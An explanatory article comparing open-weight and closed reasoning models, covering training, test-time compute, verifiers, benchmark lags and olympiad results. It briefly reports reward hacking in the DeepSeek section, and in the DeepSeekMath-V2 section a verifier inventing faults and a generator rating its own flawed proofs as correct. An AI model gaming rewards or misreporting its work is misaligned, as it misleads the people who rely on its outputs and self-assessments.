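# Can open-weight AI models match closed deep-reasoning systems, and why are long-running models hard to release?

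## What are open-weight models, and what is a deep-reasoning system?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through a website or programming interface, if at all. A deep-reasoning system is a language model set up to use a large amount of computation on one problem. The system also includes any tools, parallel attempts and checking programs used with the model. Its work on a problem can take minutes or, by late 2026, days.

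The strongest deep-reasoning systems are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. How much that lag matters depends partly on what a developer releases along with the weights, and partly on how much long thinking improves a model's answers.

### What developers publish and what they keep

A language model is a large file of numbers. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is built, has 671 billion of them (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Anyone with the file, a short program and enough hardware can run the model. Rebuilding it, or finding out why it turned out the way it did, also requires the training code and data. Developers of reasoning models can also publish or withhold the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer.

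| Level | Weights | Code | Training data | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | No | No | No | No |
| Paid service | No | No | No | The developer decides; sometimes only a summary |
| Open weights | Yes | Enough to run the model | Little or none | Yes, in full |
| Open source (strict sense) | Yes | Yes, including training code | Yes, or enough to study and rebuild the model | Yes, in full |

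People often confuse the bottom two rows. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2. By that definition, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight. Few models are open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Fully open reasoning models exist (Lambert lists Olmo 3, from November 2025), but people rarely mean them when they talk about open models catching up.

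Some releases don't fit neatly into one row. NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to the model. An unreleased model can also have outside users. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running on an Anthropic model that is not available to the public, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing.

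Unlike the other columns, the chain-of-thought column depends on who runs the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sees all of its reasoning, because the reasoning is part of the output. A company that runs the model for its customers can filter that output first. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, explains why the company showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. A raw chain is useful for monitoring a model only if nobody has trained the chain to look presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users unpolished reasoning. It also cited competitive advantage.

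### How training produces a reasoning model

Developers generally build a reasoning model in two stages. They first train it to predict text, using a very large amount of human writing, and then put it through reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and gets feedback. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes this process for o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. The first stage produces a base model. DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model continues text plausibly, but it has no settled habit of working through a problem before answering.

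The habit comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the DeepSeek experiment is an unusually clear public example. Guo and colleagues gave the base model questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question, with the reasoning and the answer in separate marked blocks. A rule-based checker compared the final answer with the known one or, for code, compiled it and ran tests. An attempt earned reward for a right answer and for keeping to the format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

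The training method scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions near the limit of the model's ability, and a base model that already gets some of them right occasionally.

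Over 10,400 training steps, the model's first-try score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The model began to check its work and change its approach during an attempt, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

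The reasoning of this experimental model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English mid-chain. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of curated examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on ordinary tasks such as writing. The AIME score barely changed, at 79.8%.

This training depends on the checker. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to mark the reasoning tasks because, under heavy training, a model tends to find answers that score well without being right, a failure known as reward hacking. For tasks that no rule can mark, they relied on human-annotated examples and kept the reinforcement learning short. This partly explains why reasoning models first did well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark.

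The finished model receives a question, writes its chain of reasoning one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it, and then writes the answer. It writes longer chains for hard questions than for easy ones.

### Three ways to spend compute on one question

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A developer can increase it by letting one chain of reasoning run longer, running many attempts in parallel, or having the model check and revise its answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls these internal, parallel and sequential scaling.

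Running one chain for longer is the most natural of them, since later steps can build on earlier ones, but it is slow. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, points out in *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, that a chain is inherently serial, so the waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck. Extra length also doesn't always help. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning at first, but then the output can become repetitive and accuracy drops.

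Running attempts in parallel avoids the wait because, with enough hardware, a hundred chains take about as long as the slowest one. Noam Brown considers this the less efficient use of compute, which makes sense because failures in one attempt can't inform the others.

Checking and revising can go either way, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give the arithmetic. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that revision spoils. The change in accuracy is

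(1 − p)r − pd

Suppose revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 2.5 points, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Revision improves accuracy only if the model starts below 80%.

Serious systems combine all three. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for competitive programming that runs sixteen threads in parallel. In each thread, the model writes a solution and then judges it several times. If every verdict is favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise the model gets one of the unfavourable verdicts, with its reasoning, and tries again, for up to sixteen rounds. At the end, the system submits the solution with the most favourable verdicts. It used an average of 7.6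 million tokens per problem, about as much text as several dozen novels.

### Why a hundred attempts need a good checker

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers correctly on 2% of attempts (p = 0.02) has about an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 attempts (k = 100).

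The difficulty is finding a correct answer among the hundred. On average only two are right, so picking one at random succeeds 2% of the time. Taking a majority vote may be worse than picking at random. If a common mistake leads to the same wrong answer 10% of the time, that answer tends to win the vote, and more attempts make it more likely to win.

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer is right. A fairly good one might pass every right answer and only one wrong answer in twenty. About two right answers and five wrong ones would then get through, and a random pick from those would be right 29% of the time, far below 87%. Even ten thousand attempts would leave the figure at 29%, because right and wrong answers would accumulate in the same proportion, so only a better verifier would raise it.

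Experiments show the same gap. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama model attempt competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best result from choosing an answer by vote or with a learned scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In programming, where tests can check the answers, repeated attempts helped a great deal. An open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 56% in 250. The arithmetic still applies, although the models are long out of date.

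Current models still fail to select correct answers they have generated, sometimes for mundane reasons. Yang and colleagues gave five low-cost reasoning models 100 programming problems and kept three candidate programs from each model for each problem. When the models chose among their own candidates, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Selecting the program that passed the most public examples, from the same candidates, raised that to 453. Much of the difference arose because the judging step often returned no usable choice, rather than because it judged poorly. Submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 correct answers.

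A model can learn to verify its own work fairly well, though. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on about 160,000 solutions already marked right or wrong. With a single submission, the full system then did as well as a perfect judge choosing among sixteen attempts by the model alone.

The formula also overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, because p differs from problem to problem and can be effectively zero. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem from Pythia, an older family of models, on a set of contest programming problems, and none was correct.

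### What each further point of accuracy costs

OpenAI's o1 announcement charted accuracy on AIME against compute used in training and, separately, against compute used when answering. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted accuracy against the length of a model's reasoning over the course of training. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and they described it as a regularity of their set-up rather than a universal law.

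A straight line on that kind of chart makes gains look easier to get than they are, because each equal step in accuracy multiplies the compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute adds ten points, then a model at 50% needs ten times the compute to reach 60%, a hundred times to reach 70% and a thousand times to reach 80%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) illustrates this with o3. At January 2025 prices, its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on a test where an untrained person could do the same task for $3.

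Forethought adds that plain repetition produces a similar graph. By the formula above, if p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success is 2% with one attempt, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. On a logarithmic axis, this rises steeply before it flattens. So the straight line by itself is weak evidence that a system reasons cleverly. Better evidence would be a steeper line than repetition gives, or a higher ceiling.

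Noam Brown is more optimistic about the same costs. Because computation gets cheaper, a run that is extremely expensive today shows what an ordinary run may do later.

### From o1 to runs that last for days

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its previous model, GPT-4o, had solved 12% of the AIME problems. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt each, 83% by a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. o1 was slow for its time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that it took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o had finished in 30 minutes. Still, a typical answer took only seconds. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o1 model thinks longer to give smarter answers* reported that OpenAI was aiming for models that think for hours, days or even weeks, on problems where the result would justify the expense, such as finding new drugs or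 proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first strong open-weight reasoning model. It scored 139.7 on the capabilities index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, above o1-preview's 135.8 and a little below the 142.7 of the full o1, which had come out a month earlier. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model without the heavy reasoning training, scored 133.1. DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, so other developers could try it. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has since passed all these scores, reaching 157.3 in July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

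Run times have grown even faster. Noam Brown summarizes the change this way: o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Today's scaffolds, the programs that keep a model or a team of models working on a task, run for days or weeks. Physical Superintelligence's system had produced its quantum-computing proof by the third day.

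In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers the next day. Alpöge worked with Claude for months rather than in a single unattended run, and told Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, told Golden that he did not yet understand the proof, although the checker had already accepted it.

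## How far behind the closed models are the open ones?

Both of those proofs came from closed models. Estimates of how far the best downloadable model trails the best closed one range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from people using "the gap" to mean different measurements.

### How to compute a lag

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its newest model, on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a common scale. Kimi scored 337, and the first closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights appeared. When Raschka repeated the calculation on 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days although neither model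 had changed. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops.

The lag can drop sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, puts DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, 9.8 months behind, the widest lag in its record. DeepSeek released R1 twenty-five days later, and Raschka puts that model 130 days behind. Raschka's figures for other flagship releases are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026. These figures show no clear trend.

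On 3 December the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. That gap is the relevant figure for someone choosing a model today. The 93 days are the age of the closed capability that Kimi matches, not the time until an open model matches Fable 5.2. That wait will show how long Fable 5.2's level of ability stays in a few companies' hands, and nobody can know its length until it ends.

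The scale is the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each candidate together, from the pattern of results, so a model from 2024 can share a scale with one from 2026 even if they took few of the same tests. The points have no natural unit, so the scores don't mean that Kimi is "92% as good" as Fable 5.2.

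An open model that stays four months behind also trails by more points than it used to, because the best closed models are improving faster. A closed model first reached 323 on this scale on 9 June 2026 and 337 on 1 September, and by 3 December the record was 368. A three-month lag therefore meant roughly 14 points at the start of September and 31 at the start of December. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before.

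### What the main measurements found

Epoch AI put the average lag at 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, which it rounded to three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points. To estimate the lag, Epoch drew one line through the record scores of closed models and another through those of open models, then averaged the horizontal distance between them. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this standard, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. At times there was no lag. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka, using a different index, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

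For January to May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months and 8 index points behind closed ones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. This time, it took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date when the best closed model so far was not significantly better. It resampled all its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index to each resample, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient, and the lag grows from four months to six if the open model's score has to be strictly higher.

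The stricter figure fits the 8-point gap better. A four-month lag would require the closed record to rise by 24 points a year and a six-month lag would require 16, while Epoch's estimate for the best reasoning models is 14. Kimi K2.6, a fair example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That was a little above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached in November, so on a strict reading it was about five months behind. It is doubtful that the lag really grew between the two measurements, since Epoch changed its method and four months lies well inside the earlier interval.

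A different kind of evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task AI models can manage. It times how long skilled people need for each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and found that the closed models' task length was 1.74 times that of the open ones. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months in this fit, so the lag is

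5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, and an open model 1.74 times worse would manage about seven.

In the same fit, open models double their task length every 3.9 months, fast enough to catch up in about eleven months. It would be unwise to rely on this projection. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, did a similar extrapolation on Artificial Analysis' other scale, the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. Raschka measured 93 days on that same date. Dborin didn't trust the line either. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the improvement in the index had come from coding.

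In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to draw a single trend across all these years. Benchmarks are built to tell current models apart, and they stop being useful once developers have improved their models so much that all of them score near the top. The researchers therefore split the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and pick a set of tests for each. They set the best result in each era to 100 and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

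In the early-scaling era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek-R1 started only 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and its May 2025 update matched o1-preview 8.5 months after that model's release. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

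Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are thin evidence for that trend, and the last halving depends on taking Opus 4.5 as the target. If the target is GPT-5.2 instead, the time falls by less than a third. The catch-up time also differs from the current lag. By the time R1's update reached the level of o1-preview, OpenAI had already released o3.

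### Public tests and private ones

Estimates of the lag differ most between benchmarks whose questions are public and those whose questions are kept private. One method sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Nine public and eight private benchmarks give about 110 usable intervals. In the first half of 2026, the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. By this measure, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

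The obvious explanation is that developers train towards public tests. Some test questions end up in the training data, and developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark to raise their scores. Closed developers can do this too, but open developers plausibly do more of it, because a high published score is their main advertisement, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can learn what to fix from the complaints of their many paying customers.

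How far R1 trailed the closed models depends on the test. By Raschka's count it was 130 days behind, measured from the release of o1-preview. On the SemiAnalysis composite, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months and an updated model to match o1-preview. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that reward a careful look at the data, open models had not caught up with o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

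But open models sometimes do well on private tests. In July 2026 Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, which sets realistic office work on a fully private set of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it an Elo rating of 1543, against 1574 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that means Fable's work would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the same week that Kimi K3 also came first, with 53%, on AutomationBench-AA, which uses a private set of 657 business workflows.

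Developers can't see the questions in a private benchmark, but they can still train on similar tasks. Many people want models that handle spreadsheets and customer records, so every developer trains for that. Hardly any have a commercial reason to train for WeirdML, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI or the trick questions of SimpleBench, which are all among the eight private benchmarks. The open models' lag of 8 to 10 months is therefore probably due to the unfamiliar tasks as well as the secret questions.

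Faulty hosting may also account for some of the lag on private tests. Testers don't like to send secret questions to a model's developer, so they run the open model through an outside host that promises not to keep the questions. Epoch AI's data includes runs of Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks and GLM-4.7 hosted by Together. If the host has a set-up bug, the model scores slightly worse and the tester may never notice. Cloutier and colleagues served open models as they would have run at release, with the sampling settings their developers recommend.

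Other flaws in the private tests favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Testing a closed model on ARC-AGI sends the questions through its developer's servers. Either kind of exposure could raise closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag, so weaker open models may not explain all of the difference in lag between public and private tests.

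### When the test changes and the models don't

The measured gap between open and closed models depends partly on which tests an index includes. On the Intelligence Index, the gap was 6 points in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By July it was 3 points, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Fable 5 at 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis revised the set of tests in September, and the gap returned to 6 points although neither model had changed. Kimi K3 now scored 44 and Fable 5 scored 50, according to results archived by the newsletter The Code. By then two newer closed models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 53.

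Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell further behind after its launch. Moonshot released it as a paid service on 23 October, twelve days before publishing the weights, and it scored 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever scored so high relative to the frontier. Six weeks later its score was about 46 or 47, which was 11 to 12 points behind the closed leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The change comes partly from the release of Fable 5.2 and partly from harder tests. The current index uses a new set of nine, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a benchmark of scientific computing.

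The old index probably understated the gap, rather than the new one exaggerating it, because a test can't separate models that all score near its top.

Nearly every model compared on GDPval-AA 1.0, an older test of professional work, now scores between 79 and 91, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5.2.

Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Whether Kimi K3 appears ahead or behind therefore depends on which closed model counts as the frontier.

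### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements begin when a closed model becomes available to the public, but its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that if Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Fable 5.

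If Fable 5.1 had waited as long before release, Kimi's lag would be 207 days, or nearly seven months, instead of 93. That overstates the correction, because a fair comparison would also subtract the time Moonshot held the finished Kimi before releasing it. But closed developers have more reason to wait, since they test for longer and can use a model themselves in the meantime.

Some closed models, like the one behind the quantum-computing proof, are never released to the public, and no index includes them. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn of this. Open models are therefore likely to trail the best existing model by more than the lags these two sources publish.

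### Chinese and American open models

Nearly all the recent open-weight leaders are Chinese. Limiting the threshold count to Chinese open models hardly changes the results since Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The best American open model is now Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. It scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days before Raschka's measurement. Ergo is 14 points and 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

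In the detailed comparison that Amazon (2026) published with the release, Kimi leads Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, while Ergo leads on all three sets of tasks that Amazon kept out of training. Perhaps Moonshot trained Kimi more heavily for the public tests. But Amazon drew its private tasks from its own businesses and presumably built Ergo for that sort of work, so the result doesn't settle which model is better for anyone else.

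### Which skills lag

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to measuring the gap with a single number. He argues that the gap varies by skill, and that the skills that count change about every 12 to 18 months. Leading American developers pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise a task and get a score. Developers who follow them, often in China, buy similar environments later at a steep discount. These developers can keep up wherever an environment resembles a well-known benchmark, but Lambert expects them to struggle as the work moves to fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is more private.

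Amazon's comparison is a good test of the gap because it covers the current leading open and closed models. The last column gives the best score among Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Best closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
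| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 29.6 | 24.5 | 57.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 69.9 |
| ProgramBench (writing programs) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 68.8 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private ultra-long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

Amazon ran most of these tests and took the other scores from public leaderboards, so small differences between models mean little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Amazon reports a score of 63.3 for Kimi, Moonshot reports 65.7 and Artificial Analysis reports 67.2. That spread is wider than the gap between Kimi and the leading closed models. The large differences between models are far too big to be explained by this kind of variation.

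Lambert is right that a single number for the gap leaves out a great deal. Kimi beats every closed model in the comparison on one programming test, DeepSWE, but gets about a third of the best closed score on another, ProgramBench. Lambert's forecast about professional work was less accurate. Open models get some of their best results on business workflows and their worst in software and science, where he thought they could keep up more easily. The length and unfamiliarity of a task seem to matter more than its field.

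Open models also trail on other tests. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41% at finding several facts scattered through a million-token text. This is consistent with Lambert's experience that users of open models have to clear the model's working memory and start again more often. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about 7 months on spatial reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag in cyber skills.

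Closed models also vary widely. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 60 tasks that require the judgement of a very senior engineer, such as noticing that technically correct code is still the wrong thing to ship. Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 50.6%, while Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scores 16.1%, close to the open Kimi K3.1 Pro's 16.7%. The gap on this test is between Anthropic and most other developers, and it has little to do with whether the weights are published.

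The ultra-long tasks best show why measuring the lag in months can mislead. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, solves 7.3% of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 13.1%, and the closed model Fable 5.2 solves 72.6%. Kimi is less than eight months behind, because it beats the closed model from April. But the best closed models improved so much in those months that Kimi solves less than a fifth as many tasks as Fable 5.2.

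## Can more thinking time close the gap?

One way to try to close the gap is to let the weaker model think for longer. Extra test-time compute raises the scores of both open and closed models, and anyone who has the weights can use as much of it as they can afford. Several teams have tried this on olympiad problems, where the medal cutoffs provide a fixed target, and they reached gold a few months after the closed systems did. The approach has not worked as well on research problems so far.

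### The mark to match

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points. Contestants write proofs and lose marks for gaps in the argument, even if the answer is right. About 8% of them win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), whose *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* announced Google DeepMind's result that July. OpenAI had announced its own result two days earlier. Willison's post of the same title notes that both systems scored 35 out of 42 by solving Problems 1 to 5 and failing Problem 6. The minimum score for gold was also 35. Only Google had entered officially and had its result certified, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI tested its model on the problems without entering.

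### Five thousand programs and fifty submissions

The first open-weight gold came in programming, at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, and the 2025 problems were divided into 39 subtasks. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask, so they can use the official grader as a perfect verifier, but only for up to 50 submissions per problem.

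Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, built a system around that limit:

1. The model writes 5,000 programs for each subtask, independently of one another. The system discards those that don't compile.
2. The model also writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The system keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers pass it, and stops when it has 100.
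3. The system runs every candidate on all 100 inputs and groups the candidates whose outputs are identical. Nobody knows the right outputs at this stage, so the grouping only shows which programs behave alike.
4. Each group enters one program in a tournament, the one with the longest reasoning behind it. It meets ten randomly chosen opponents, and each time the model reads both programs and picks the better one. The number of wins decides the group's rank.
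5. The system submits programs one at a time, starting with the last and usually hardest subtask and taking one from each group in order of rank. It moves on once a program gets full marks.

The system scored 446.75 out of 600 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. This was narrowly a gold-medal score, as the best silver medallist had 436.72. OpenAI's closed system had scored 533.29, which would have placed it sixth among the contestants.

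Going from 50 programs per subtask to 5,000 raised the score from 332 to 447, or about 57 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, the open model would need about another 30-fold increase to reach OpenAI's score. The rate probably wouldn't hold, because the system got worse at finding its best programs as the pool grew.

How the system chose its submissions mattered about as much as how many programs it had to choose from. All scores below come from the same 5,000 programs per subtask.

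| How the system chose what to submit | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| At random | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs most programs agreed with | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each group | 406 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoned program from each group | 447 |

Choosing programs by popularity was hardly better than chance when correct ones were this rare. The tournament was a useful but imperfect way to identify good programs. It ranked the group containing the best available program among the top 50 in 35 of the 39 subtasks, and playing more than ten matches per group barely helped.

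Samadi and colleagues gave four open models 5,000 attempts per subtask, and only gpt-oss-120b produced programs good enough for gold. They scored the best program in each pool, as if submissions were unlimited, so no method of selecting among the attempts could have scored higher. Qwen3-235B-A22B did better than DeepSeek's updated R1 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b with few attempts, but it gained less from additional attempts.

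Part of the reason is how long each model can usefully think. The gpt-oss models wrote longer reasoning on hard problems and kept improving up to their limit of 120,000 tokens, while Qwen stopped improving at about 48,000. R1 was still improving when it reached its limit of 64,000.

The method also requires a great deal of computation. It used 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and another 7.3 billion for the tournament, or about 2.4 billion per problem. Zhang and colleagues' system, which had learned to verify its own solutions, used about 1/300 as many per problem in its own contests.

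### Checking a proof without an answer key

Checking a proof means reading it, whereas a program can be tested by running it. Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't teach it to write sound proofs, since it can reach the right number by bad reasoning. In November 2025, four months after the two closed systems' gold results, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described an open-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to find flaws in proofs, including its own.

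They started with the verifier. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier read a problem and a proof, listed the faults it found and gave a score of its own. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

This has a loophole, because a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. When the team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, the average grade for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate.

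Next came the proof generator, which has to write a proof and then a critical assessment of it. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment)

A worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if the generator rates it as perfect, but 0.24 if the generator correctly rates it as a failure and justifies that rating well. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. The incentive was needed because the generator had tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find the errors.

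For the hardest problems, a single model both wrote and checked proofs in a long search. It wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the reports from its checks (preferring reports that described a fault), and wrote a new proof from each proof-report pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

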